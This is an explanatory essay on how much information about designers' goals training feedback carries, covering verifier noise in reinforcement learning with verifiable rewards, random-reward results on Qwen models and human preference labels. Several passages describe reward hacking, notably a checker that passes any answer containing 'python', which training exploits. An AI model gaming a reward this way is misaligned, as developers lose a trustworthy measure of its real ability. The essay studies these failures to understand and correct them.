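# Raw feedback bits and bits about the intended objective in AI alignment training

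## Entropy, mutual information and the chain from goal to training signal

Developers shape an AI model's behaviour partly through feedback. They score, label or critique its outputs in writing, then adjust the model to do better by that measure. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, offers two ways to measure how much information this feedback contains. Entropy measures how unpredictable the feedback is. Mutual information measures how much the feedback reduces uncertainty about something else, here the intended objective, meaning the behaviour or outcomes the designers want. If a rater picks the better of two answers by tossing a fair coin, the label has the maximum entropy for a two-way choice but no mutual information with the intended objective.

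The gap matters for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because some arguments there rely on counting bits of feedback. One such argument is that dense feedback, which gives many values per attempt, makes alignment easier. A count of bits supports a conclusion about a model's goals only to the extent that the bits are about those goals.

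### How feedback changes a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before any feedback training, it learns to predict text. It can then assign a probability to any continuation of a prompt, and it writes an answer by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

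Feedback training adds a loop. The model receives a prompt and produces an output. A person, a second network or a program then scores the output, and a training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly so that outputs with high scores become more probable. In the simplest version of the method the shift is:

change in parameters = step size × score × gradient of log p(output | prompt)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of a given output fastest. The output's score sets how far the parameters move in that direction, and a negative score reverses the step. Developers repeat the training loop many thousands of times.

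Feedback enters this formula only through the score. A pass or fail verdict may change billions of parameters, but the network and the output it has just produced determine the two possible updates. The verdict only selects between them, so it contributes at most one bit.

Scores come in several forms. An outcome reward is one score for a whole attempt, often pass or fail. A preference label is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs. The preference label is a convenient example because its two values keep the arithmetic short.

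### Entropy and mutual information

The Informational Turn's *MTC overview* (2012), an introduction to Shannon's theory, explains entropy with a raffle. Eight people hold one ticket each, and the draw produces log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the winner. A card from an ordinary deck produces log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. A card from a deck of 52 kings of spades produces none, because everybody knew the result beforehand. Where the possible values y of a signal Y have unequal probabilities, entropy is an average over them:

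Ent(Y) = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A binary label has an entropy of 1 bit if its two values are equally likely. If raters choose the first answer nine times in ten, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. Textbooks write entropy as H, but below, H stands for the rater's judgement.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once some other quantity X is known:

Ent(Y | X) = Σ p(x) Ent(Y | X = x)

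Let X be the prompt together with the output, or pair of outputs, being judged. The raw feedback bits are Ent(Y | X), the entropy of the feedback signal Y given X. Conditioning on X means that variation in the model's own writing isn't counted as feedback.

Entropy also depends on whose probabilities are used. Here we use those of an observer who can see the outputs but doesn't know the verdict or exactly what the designers want. For example, if a test suite always gives the same verdict on the same program, that verdict has zero entropy for an engineer who has already run the suite, but it can have a full bit for a learner without access to the tests.

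Now let G be the goal in the case at hand, for instance which of two answers the designers would prefer if they understood both perfectly. The mutual information between goal and signal is:

I(G; Y | X) = Ent(Y | X) − Ent(Y | G, X)

The mutual information between the goal G and the signal Y, given X, is the uncertainty about the signal minus the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who knew the goal. That remaining uncertainty must come from something other than the goal. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals Ent(G | X) − Ent(G | Y, X), the amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the goal.

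I(G; Y | X) has two upper limits. It cannot exceed Ent(Y | X), because the formula subtracts an entropy from Ent(Y | X), and the entropy of a signal with discrete values is never negative. A signal therefore never carries more information about the goal than it has raw feedback bits, and the two are equal only when the goal completely determines the signal. By the symmetric form, the information cannot exceed Ent(G | X) either. For example, a rater who scores answers from 1 to 1,000 can deliver almost 10 raw bits per answer, but if the question is whether the answer is acceptable, the score can provide at most one bit of information about it.

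### The chain from goal to signal

Between what designers want and what the training algorithm receives, somebody has to form a judgement. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models human feedback as a cascade with two stages. With G for the goal, H for the judgement and Y for the recorded signal, and with the context X in view throughout, the cascade is:

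G → H → Y

The chain can lose information at either arrow. A rater who overlooks an error in a long proof loses it between goal and judgement. A rater who sees the error but clicks the wrong button loses it between judgement and signal, as does a rater who must reduce a considered opinion to "A" or "B". The chain also describes automatic checkers if H is the standard the engineers wrote into the tests. Tests that omit an important case then lose information at the first arrow, and a checker that times out on a correct program loses it at the second.

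The arrows express an assumption, namely that the goal affects the signal only through the judgement. Anybody who knew the judgement could predict the label no better by learning the goal as well. Statisticians call such a sequence a Markov chain, and for every Markov chain the data-processing inequality holds:

I(G; Y | X) ≤ I(G; H | X)

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Given X, the information that the judgement H and the label Y jointly carry about the goal G equals both I(G; H | X) + I(G; Y | H, X) and I(G; Y | X) + I(G; H | Y, X). In a Markov chain from G to H to Y, the term I(G; Y | H, X) is zero, because the label adds nothing about the goal once the judgement is known. Therefore I(G; H | X) equals I(G; Y | X) plus I(G; H | Y, X), and since this last term cannot be negative, I(G; Y | X) cannot exceed I(G; H | X).

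The same reasoning gives I(G; Y | X) ≤ I(H; Y | X), so the chain passes on no more information than the narrower of its two stages. Cao defines each stage's capacity as the most information it could pass on under its constraints, and treats the cognitive stage, from values to judgement, as the usual bottleneck. The support for this comes from cognitive science experiments, which suggest that people plan with simplified versions of a task.

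Training comes after the labels in the chain. An algorithm that averages the labels, filters them or fits a network to them only processes Y, so the update can contain no more information about the goal than the labels did. This limit applies only to what the feedback adds, and the model may already contain a good deal of information about human goals from the text it learned to predict.

### One label, worked through

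Suppose a rater compares two answers, and before the comparison each is equally likely to be the better one. The rater's judgement matches the goal in 80% of cases. The recorded label matches the judgement in 90% of cases, because of slips and a confusing interface. Errors are equally frequent in both directions, and a slip is no more likely after a wrong judgement than after a right one. Four things can then happen:

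| Judgement matches goal | Label matches judgement | Probability | Label matches goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.72 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.08 | no |
| no | yes | 0.18 | no |
| no | no | 0.02 | yes |

The label agrees with the goal in 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of cases, including the 2% in which two mistakes cancel. Both labels are equally probable overall, so the label has 1 raw bit. For somebody who knew the goal, the label would still be uncertain, with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26:

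Ent(Y | G, X) = − 0.74 log₂ 0.74 − 0.26 log₂ 0.26 ≈ 0.83 bits

The label therefore carries about 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 bits about the goal. An observer who started at 50% becomes 74% confident in the answer the label favours, and that answer is wrong in about a quarter of cases.

The other 0.83 bits have two sources. The recording stage accounts for 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if the rater's judgement were known. The remaining 0.36 bits are information about where that judgement departs from the goal. The label therefore carries 0.53 bits about the rater's judgement, and only about a third of that concerns what the designers wanted. A training algorithm that becomes very good at predicting labels learns both the information about the goal and the information about the rater's departures from it.

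Repairing the judgement would also help more than repairing the interface. A perfect interface would raise the information about the goal from 0.17 to 0.28 bits, which is all that the judgement contains. Perfect judgement with the same faulty interface would raise it to 0.53 bits. The raw count would stay at exactly 1 bit in both cases, so measuring the entropy of the labels would not reveal either improvement.

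A figure like 80% can mask three kinds of failure. Random error varies from label to label and averages out over repeated labels. Systematic error is common to repeated labels, so averaging does not remove it, as when every rater prefers the longer answer. Gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when the model being trained finds outputs that score well in a way the designers did not intend. For a single label, random and systematic errors of the same frequency give the same 0.17 bits. Gaming undermines the calculation because the 80% holds for a particular mix of outputs, and training changes that mix, possibly towards outputs on which raters make mistakes.

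### One case and the whole objective

The goal G in the example was the answer to one question about one pair. The full intended objective, Θ, is a rule that covers every output the model might produce, including outputs that raters never see and outputs for prompts that nobody has tried yet.

A label can carry information about a particular case without carrying any about the general rule, Θ. Suppose the designers are already known to want valid proofs, and a rater compares two proofs, one of which contains an error. The label can carry up to one bit about which proof is valid, but none about Θ. By contrast, when a rater compares a true but blunt answer with a kind but evasive one, the facts are clear and the label is evidence about what the designers value. In general, the goal in a case depends on both the rule and the facts, so the chain becomes Θ → G → H → Y, and the data-processing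 inequality gives I(Θ; Y | X) ≤ I(G; Y | X).

Labels also overlap. A hundred comparisons between blunt and evasive answers may settle a hundred cases but repeatedly give information about the same small part of the rule. Suppose the rule is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, so identifying it takes 10 bits. If each label provides at most 0.17 bits, no method could identify the rule from fewer than 58 labels, and any overlap raises that number. The 0.17 bits are information about one case. Whether feedback has identified what the designers want depends on how much information it gives about the objective, Θ, and the total information about the cases is only an upper bound on that amount.

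Cao turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. Imagine M equally likely targets, each with one action that suits it and fails for all the others. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then says that any learner, however clever, must err with a probability of at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

where I is the information in bits that the feedback carries about the target. With 1,024 targets and 3 bits of information, the learner fails at least 60% of the time. The preprint draws the conclusion that more labels alone cannot break through this floor while the complexity of the values and the capacity of the channel stay fixed. The second condition does most of the work. If many labels bear on one unchanging objective and their errors are independent, the labels can jointly carry more information than any one of them, I rises and the floor sinks. If the labels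 share an error, extra labels may add very little.

With 9 bits of information, the formula gives a floor of zero, so the inequality allows the learner to succeed every time but doesn't guarantee it.

### Bits "about" human values

This asymmetry was central to an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The outline of John Wentworth's talk, *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search space down to solutions compatible with them. A commenter objected that such bits are easy to get, since pointing a camera at almost anything in today's world or reading the internet yields information about human values. The commenter argued that the hard part is that nobody knows how to use this information to make an advanced AI system aim at any particular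 final result.

Wentworth, who appears to have written the replies, treated these as one problem. He argued that a bit is the ability to cut a search space in half, so people who cannot use a signal to narrow the space towards human values have no information about those values. The commenter objected that this departs from the technical meaning: "Information is an upper bound, not a lower bound." A very high-capacity channel to somebody who speaks another language still leaves a translation problem, which more capacity will not solve.

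The answer conceded part of the point and changed the emphasis. Shannon's formula measures the amount of information without defining what information is, or what makes it about one thing rather than another. On this restatement, the difficulty lies less in the number of bits than in "getting bits which are actually 'about' 'human values'". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* quotes Shannon's doubt that a single concept of information could serve every application of the theory. It also describes how Warren Weaver separated the technical problem of quantity from the semantic problem of meaning and from the problem of how information affects behaviour.

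Specifying the observer resolves some of the disagreement. If a rater always picks the worse answer, each label carries a full bit about the goal for an observer who knows this. But if the observer thinks the rater is equally likely to be reliable or perverse, a single label carries no information about the goal, since either label fits either goal equally well. Similarly, a foreign speaker is informative to a listener who knows the language and close to noise for one who doesn't. Wentworth's position is reasonable if the count uses the learner's own probabilities, and the commenter's is reasonable if it uses those of someone who already knows how to interpret the signal.

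The commenter is still right that an ordinary training algorithm using the perverse rater's labels would raise the probability of the worse answer every time, even though an informed observer could recover the goal perfectly from those labels. Mutual information measures how much could be learned from a signal with the best possible use of it, but training may use the signal differently. High mutual information therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will pursue the goal, though no algorithm can succeed without it unless the missing information comes from elsewhere.

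## Pass-or-fail rewards: accurate, noisy and random

The simplest outcome reward is pass or fail. A verifier, which is a program or model that determines whether an answer is correct, checks a final maths answer against an answer key or runs a generated program against a set of tests, then returns 1 or 0. Researchers call training on these results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models have gone through it. An accurate verifier, a noisy one and a coin toss can all provide close to one raw bit per attempt, but they differ greatly in how much information they provide about correctness, which for now stands in for the goal G.

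### Accurate verdicts

Take an observer who sees an attempt, cannot tell whether it is right, and knows only that the model passes a fraction p of the time. The raw feedback bits per attempt are then:

Ent(Y | X) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. If the verifier makes no mistakes, correctness fully determines the verdict, so every raw bit is about correctness.

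The average hides a very uneven supply. At a pass rate of 1%, each fail carries about 0.014 bits and each pass 6.6 bits, but a developer needs some 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one pass. The most common algorithm in this area, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the shortage worse. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which takes the place of the score in the update formula of the previous section:

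advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If every attempt in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the parameters do not change. With groups of 16 and a pass rate of 1%, that happens 85% of the time.

A verdict also carries less information than the right answer would. Suppose a learner assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers. Learning which one is right yields 1.49 bits on average. If the learner instead draws one answer from those probabilities and is told only "pass" or "fail", it gets 0.91 bits on average. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the verdict never carries more information than the right answer, because anyone who knew the right answer could work out the verdict.

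*LoRA Without Regret*, an article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the count to whole training runs. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which makes about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest add-on had 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that much information, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts.

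Even 320,000 bits is probably too high. When a verifier only checks final answers against a key, all the verdicts on one problem depend on a single unknown, the right answer. If 32 attempts end in seven different answers, only eight patterns of verdicts are possible (one of the seven is right, or none is), so the group carries at most 3 bits rather than 32. Ten thousand such problems would supply at most 30,000 bits.

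In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares the information from pass-or-fail rewards with the information from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that already predicts text well learns much less from each new token, about 3 bits for most of pretraining by Ord's estimate. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt at a long software task could run to a million tokens. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

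These are upper limits, as Ord says, and a model may learn less. He adds that the value of a bit depends on its content. For example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is information, but it may be of little value.

Reinforcement learning can take a model from rarely solving a type of task to solving it almost always within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, although the bit counts alone suggest that it should barely work. A good explanation is that pretraining supplies many bits about the wrong loss (the quantity that training reduces), while reinforcement learning supplies few bits about the right one. Most of the tokens in a text have little bearing on whether an attempt at a task succeeds, so most of what pretraining delivers is noise to somebody who cares about success, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict concerns only success. This also explains why reinforcement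 learning depends on a strong starting model. A few relevant bits are enough if the model is already close to the desired behaviour, but they would never be enough to teach it English.

Some evidence for this is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts tends to do worse than training it on pass-or-fail verdicts, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. The comparison is not clean, because imitating only the successes also discards the failures.

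The argument is right to replace entropy with mutual information, but it assumes a perfectly specified reward, so it counts bits about success as bits about the goal. Even a flawless answer checker may not satisfy that assumption. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models to schedule activities and to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list, using datasets in which each puzzle had exactly one best solution. Scores rose, but often because training reinforced superficial heuristics rather than teaching the models new strategies. If the designers wanted sound reasoning, a right answer reached through unsound reasoning is a false pass, and no improvement in answer checking would catch it.

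### Noisy verdicts

Real verifiers also get the answers themselves wrong. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that pass. Their difference is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 if right and wrong attempts pass equally often, and negative if wrong attempts pass more often.

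Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, and half of all attempts are correct. Then 70% of attempts pass, and each verdict carries 0.88 raw bits, the entropy of a 70/30 split. If we already knew whether the attempt was correct, our uncertainty about the verdict would be 0.47 bits for correct attempts and 1 bit for wrong ones, or 0.73 on average. The difference, 0.15 bits, is the information the verdict carries about correctness. The table compares this verifier with others, with half of all attempts correct in every case.

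| Reward | TPR | FPR | J | Raw bits | Bits about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy and inverted | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Fully inverted | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The coin toss has more raw bits than the noisy verifier, which at least knows something.

Differences of this size occur in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier as a noisy channel with these two kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi (2026) quote that paper's measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model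 verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If half the answers were correct, the raw counts would be almost identical, at 0.99 bits for the rule-based checker and 0.98 for the language model, but the information about correctness would be 0.75 and 0.20 bits.

The bottom rows of the table are the awkward ones. A fully inverted verifier is like the rater who always picks the worse answer: an informed observer loses nothing, but ordinary training moves towards the wrong answers. A short calculation shows why. Write c = 1 for a correct attempt and c = 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then:

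average reward = FPR + J × c

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FPR and leaves J times the difference between an attempt's correctness and the group average. Training therefore makes correct attempts more probable when J is positive and wrong attempts more probable when J is negative. If J is negative, more information makes training favor wrong attempts more reliably.

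Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the course of training. Let w be the probability that the model gives a wrong solution, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the step size. Then:

rate of change of w = − η × (J ÷ σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether errors die out or take over. At J = 0, the model only drifts. For any positive J, the equation predicts that errors eventually vanish and that verifier noise affects only how fast. With perfect verdicts, w eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is training time, but if the verifier rejects some correct answers, w shrinks only as 1/t.

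To test the boundary, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs and corrupted the test results at chosen rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The right-hand side of the equation is zero at w = 1, so a model that never produces a correct solution learns nothing even when every verdict is correct.

J and mutual information are related, but verifiers with the same J can provide different amounts of information about correctness. For example, a lenient verifier that accepts every correct answer and 60% of wrong ones has J = 0.4, as does a strict one that accepts 40% of correct answers and no wrong ones. If only a tenth of attempts are correct, the lenient verifier provides 0.94 raw bits and 0.07 bits about correctness. The strict one provides 0.24 raw bits and 0.15 bits about correctness, which is about twice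 the information about correctness from a quarter of the raw bits. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, models reached 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The difference in information may be part of the reason models did better when most errors were false rejections.

Models can learn well despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. At a 40% flip rate, J is 0.2, and if half the attempts are correct, each verdict carries about 0.03 bits about correctness instead of 1. This 97% reduction in information lowered the final score by only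 3.9 points because the errors had no consistent direction and largely cancelled out over many updates.

"Rate, not fate" is too optimistic as a general rule. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same series at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower progress. A delay can also become a permanent loss, because training stops when the budget runs out and developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tested random flips with such a penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data. Gupta and Joshi put the resulting losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of these losses may come from the training set-up, which left out a standard safeguard.

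A developer who knows the error rates can repair the direction of the update. The adjusted reward

(reward − FPR) ÷ J

averages 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, even when J is negative. This is the informed observer's trick of reading the verdicts backwards, built into the algorithm. Cai and colleagues derive an unbiased correction of this kind and a second one that needs only the rate of false rejections. Neither adds any information about correctness to the verdicts, and dividing by a small J magnifies the noise. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi give gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward.

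Such corrections assume that errors occur at random among correct attempts and among incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, introduced systematic errors by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Correcting with the true error rates did not help.

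The most harmful errors are those the model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues built arithmetic tasks with a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python". Final accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. J could still have looked excellent before training. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at that point, J is 0.99, and it collapses only as training makes the word common in the outputs. By then nearly every answer passes, so the raw feedback carries almost no bits either. A version of the loophole that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the word gave too small an advantage for training to amplify. Gupta and Joshi conclude from cases like these that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. However, their evidence comes mostly from one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model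 used one from the Qwen family.

### Random rewards

The dependence on Qwen matters because of an experiment with rewards that carry no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, on progressively worse rewards. They measured the change in its MATH-500 score in percentage points.

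| Reward | What earned a pass | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| One example | the correct answer, on a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | chance, with a fixed probability | 21.4 |
| Format | an answer in the expected box notation | 13.8 |

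The random reward depended on neither the problem nor the attempt, so all of its raw bits were noise. Those bits still affected training, since two runs with different coin tosses would end with different parameters. Yet the random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct answers. The result with incorrect labels is just as odd, since a reward that never goes to a right answer has a J below zero and should have lowered accuracy.

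Shao and colleagues found that the spurious rewards that helped Qwen often did not improve Llama3 or OLMo2, and that random rewards lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 6.4 points. The ground-truth reward did better than the alternatives on these models. So the random reward brought out something in Qwen that the other models lacked.

Shao and colleagues point to a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model reasons through a problem by writing Python code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards, and its answers were more often right when they included code. If that is the source of the gain, other ways of producing the habit should work too. The Spurious Rewards team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the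 prompt raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points. The team also found that using a block of meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, again with no training.

When coin tosses decide the rewards, the average advantage for any given attempt is zero, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Code answers are in the majority, so they collect most of the rewards, but they also collect most of the downward pushes that unrewarded attempts receive. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* use this to show that being in the majority does not explain how random rewards can strengthen the habit of answering in code.

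The slides instead explain the gain as a side effect of clipping. GRPO limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, an upward push stops counting once the probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a downward push stops counting once it drops below 0.8 times. For a token with a probability of 0.10, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, and both can take effect. For a token at 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes always count in full. On average, random pushes therefore slightly raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely. When the team removed clipping in several ways, results became more erratic and the average gain shrank to little or nothing.

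This dependence on detail makes replication easy to get wrong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random-reward training to probe what models can do, points out that clipping can be switched on but have no effect. If the algorithm computes the old and new probabilities in the same way and from the same parameters, their ratio is exactly 1, so it never reaches a clipping limit.

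The slides suggest more mundane reasons why training on incorrect labels can help. An attempt has to present its answer in the right format to match any label, so the reward partly rewards correct formatting. The wrong answers used as labels also tend to come from fairly sensible reasoning, and a few are variants of the right answer that the software failed to recognise. Such a reward can therefore favour useful habits even while it rejects every correct answer.

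### Challenges to the random-reward result

The most serious challenge comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which argues that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi quote. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Most of the benefit from random rewards also disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

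*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the model's memories of leaked problems to a particular circuit and reports that scaling parts of that circuit up or down strengthens or weakens the performance that depends on those memories. However, the study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

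Another objection is that training improved the models less than reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the starting scores in each with official or standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested correctly. If a model loses marks for putting its answer in the wrong place or running out of space, training can raise its score a great deal without making it any better at mathematics. The sensitivity to a placeholder prompt makes this objection hard to dismiss.

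The reported gains have also changed. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, described an earlier version of the results in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, with gains of 24.6 points from the ground-truth reward and 15.8 from the random one.

Some researchers doubt that leaks and clipping fully explain the gains from spurious rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2025) agree that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model's outputs less varied and more confident. But they find that greater confidence alone does not improve scores, and they offer a model of how spurious rewards could still help where no leak exists. Gupta and Joshi describe a related view, in which gains depend on the strength of the starting model, clipping is too weak to carry a signal, and gains also appear outside the Qwen family. They treat the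 mechanism as an open question, which seems fair because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

Whether the gains came from leaked answers, better formatting or a revived coding habit, the useful information was already in the model before the first reward. In the revised abstract they published in February 2026, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) makes a similar argument about verifiable rewards more generally. It reports that training improved behaviour by changing which outputs a model produces, without reshaping its internal representations of errors in arithmetic.

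### Inferring information from a gain in score

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which does not limit how much a score can change when training brings out what the model has already learned. A 20-point rise in a score after training therefore does not show that the reward carried information about correctness.

The comparison with a random reward under identical settings is more informative. In the published results, rewarding correct answers gained 7.7 points more than rewarding at random. That difference, unlike the full 29.1 points, may be the contribution of information, though it is not a measurement in bits. Both rewards may have brought out the same memories and habits, and the random run may have left little room for improvement on that test. On the leak-free benchmark, where random rewards gave no stable gain, nearly all of the improvement from rewarding correct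 answers would count as information's contribution.

A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret. Llama collapsed even though its rewards carried information, and a fully inverted verifier would ruin a model while supplying a full bit per attempt. Even a perfect checker doesn't help a model that never solves a problem.

The more direct method is to check the verdicts instead of using scores. A developer can take a sample of the model's own attempts, have a trusted judge decide which are correct, and calculate the verifier's true and false positive rates. Those two rates and the share of correct attempts give the mutual information, by the same arithmetic as in the table above. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the error rates at the start and end of training, because a verifier's errors depend on what the model writes. If the verifier becomes easier to fool, J will fall even while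 the training reward rises. A trusted judge is usually available at some price for mathematics and code, but there may be no answer key for which of two answers a person ought to prefer.

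## Human preference labels: random error and systematic error

When a task has no answer key, developers ask people which of two outputs is better. These preference labels are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most chat assistants have gone through. Raters make mistakes, but developers can't count them directly because they don't have the right label for every pair. They can measure how often two raters agree, although raters who agree may both be wrong.

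### What agreement between raters can show

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs, all pairs are equally hard, and the raters' errors are independent. If each rater is right with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

This gives q ≈ 0.84. If both answers were equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a label that is right 84% of the time carries about 0.36 bits about the goal. The equation has a second solution, q ≈ 0.16, because two raters who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right.

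The 0.36 bits depend heavily on the assumptions. All four situations below produce 73% agreement:

| Situation | Label matches goal | Bits about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all pairs equally hard | 84% | 0.36 |
| 46% of pairs obvious, coin tosses on the rest | 73% | 0.46 |
| Shared judgement that is right 80% of the time, independent slips | 70% | 0.12 |
| Shared judgement unrelated to the goal, independent slips | 50% | 0 |

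The figure in the second row assumes an observer who can tell the obvious pairs from the others. In the last two rows, the raters agree because they make the same mistakes. Adding raters from the same pool would not reveal these mistakes, because the new raters would make them too. A better judge is needed, such as a specialist who spends an hour on a pair that ordinary raters decide in a minute.

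How well a model can predict the labels is an equally ambiguous measure of their quality. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven preference datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. To estimate how predictable the labels were, they trained a reward model, a network that learns from preference labels to score new outputs. It averaged 0.766 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall is random error. But a bias that all raters share makes labels easier to predict, so a higher score could mean either better raters or raters with more similar biases.

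Some labels go wrong because the rater had no real preference to report. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people often rate a greeting or a routine fact only because the task demands it. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it by whichever aspect stands out, and under time pressure they may fall back on superficial features. Ratings given without a preference should be mostly random error. Judging by what stands out can produce random or systematic error. The errors largely cancel if raters notice different aspects, but not if they all respond to a confident tone.

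One remedy in that paper is an "unsure" option. Suppose a rater knows the better answer in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest, and the observer cannot tell the guesses from the known answers. Forced choices are right 75% of the time and carry 0.19 bits each about the goal. If the rater can answer "unsure" instead of guessing, each label carries 0.5 bits on average, because the observer knows which choices to trust.

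### A hundred labels on one pair

In the first section's worked example, the rater's judgement matched the goal in 80% of cases, and the label matched the judgement in 90%. Suppose a developer collects many labels on the same pair. The labels all reflect one judgement, either because the same rater gives them all or because every rater overlooks the same error, but each label can independently fail to match that judgement.

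| Labels | Raw bits | Bits about the judgement | Bits about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 47.9 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

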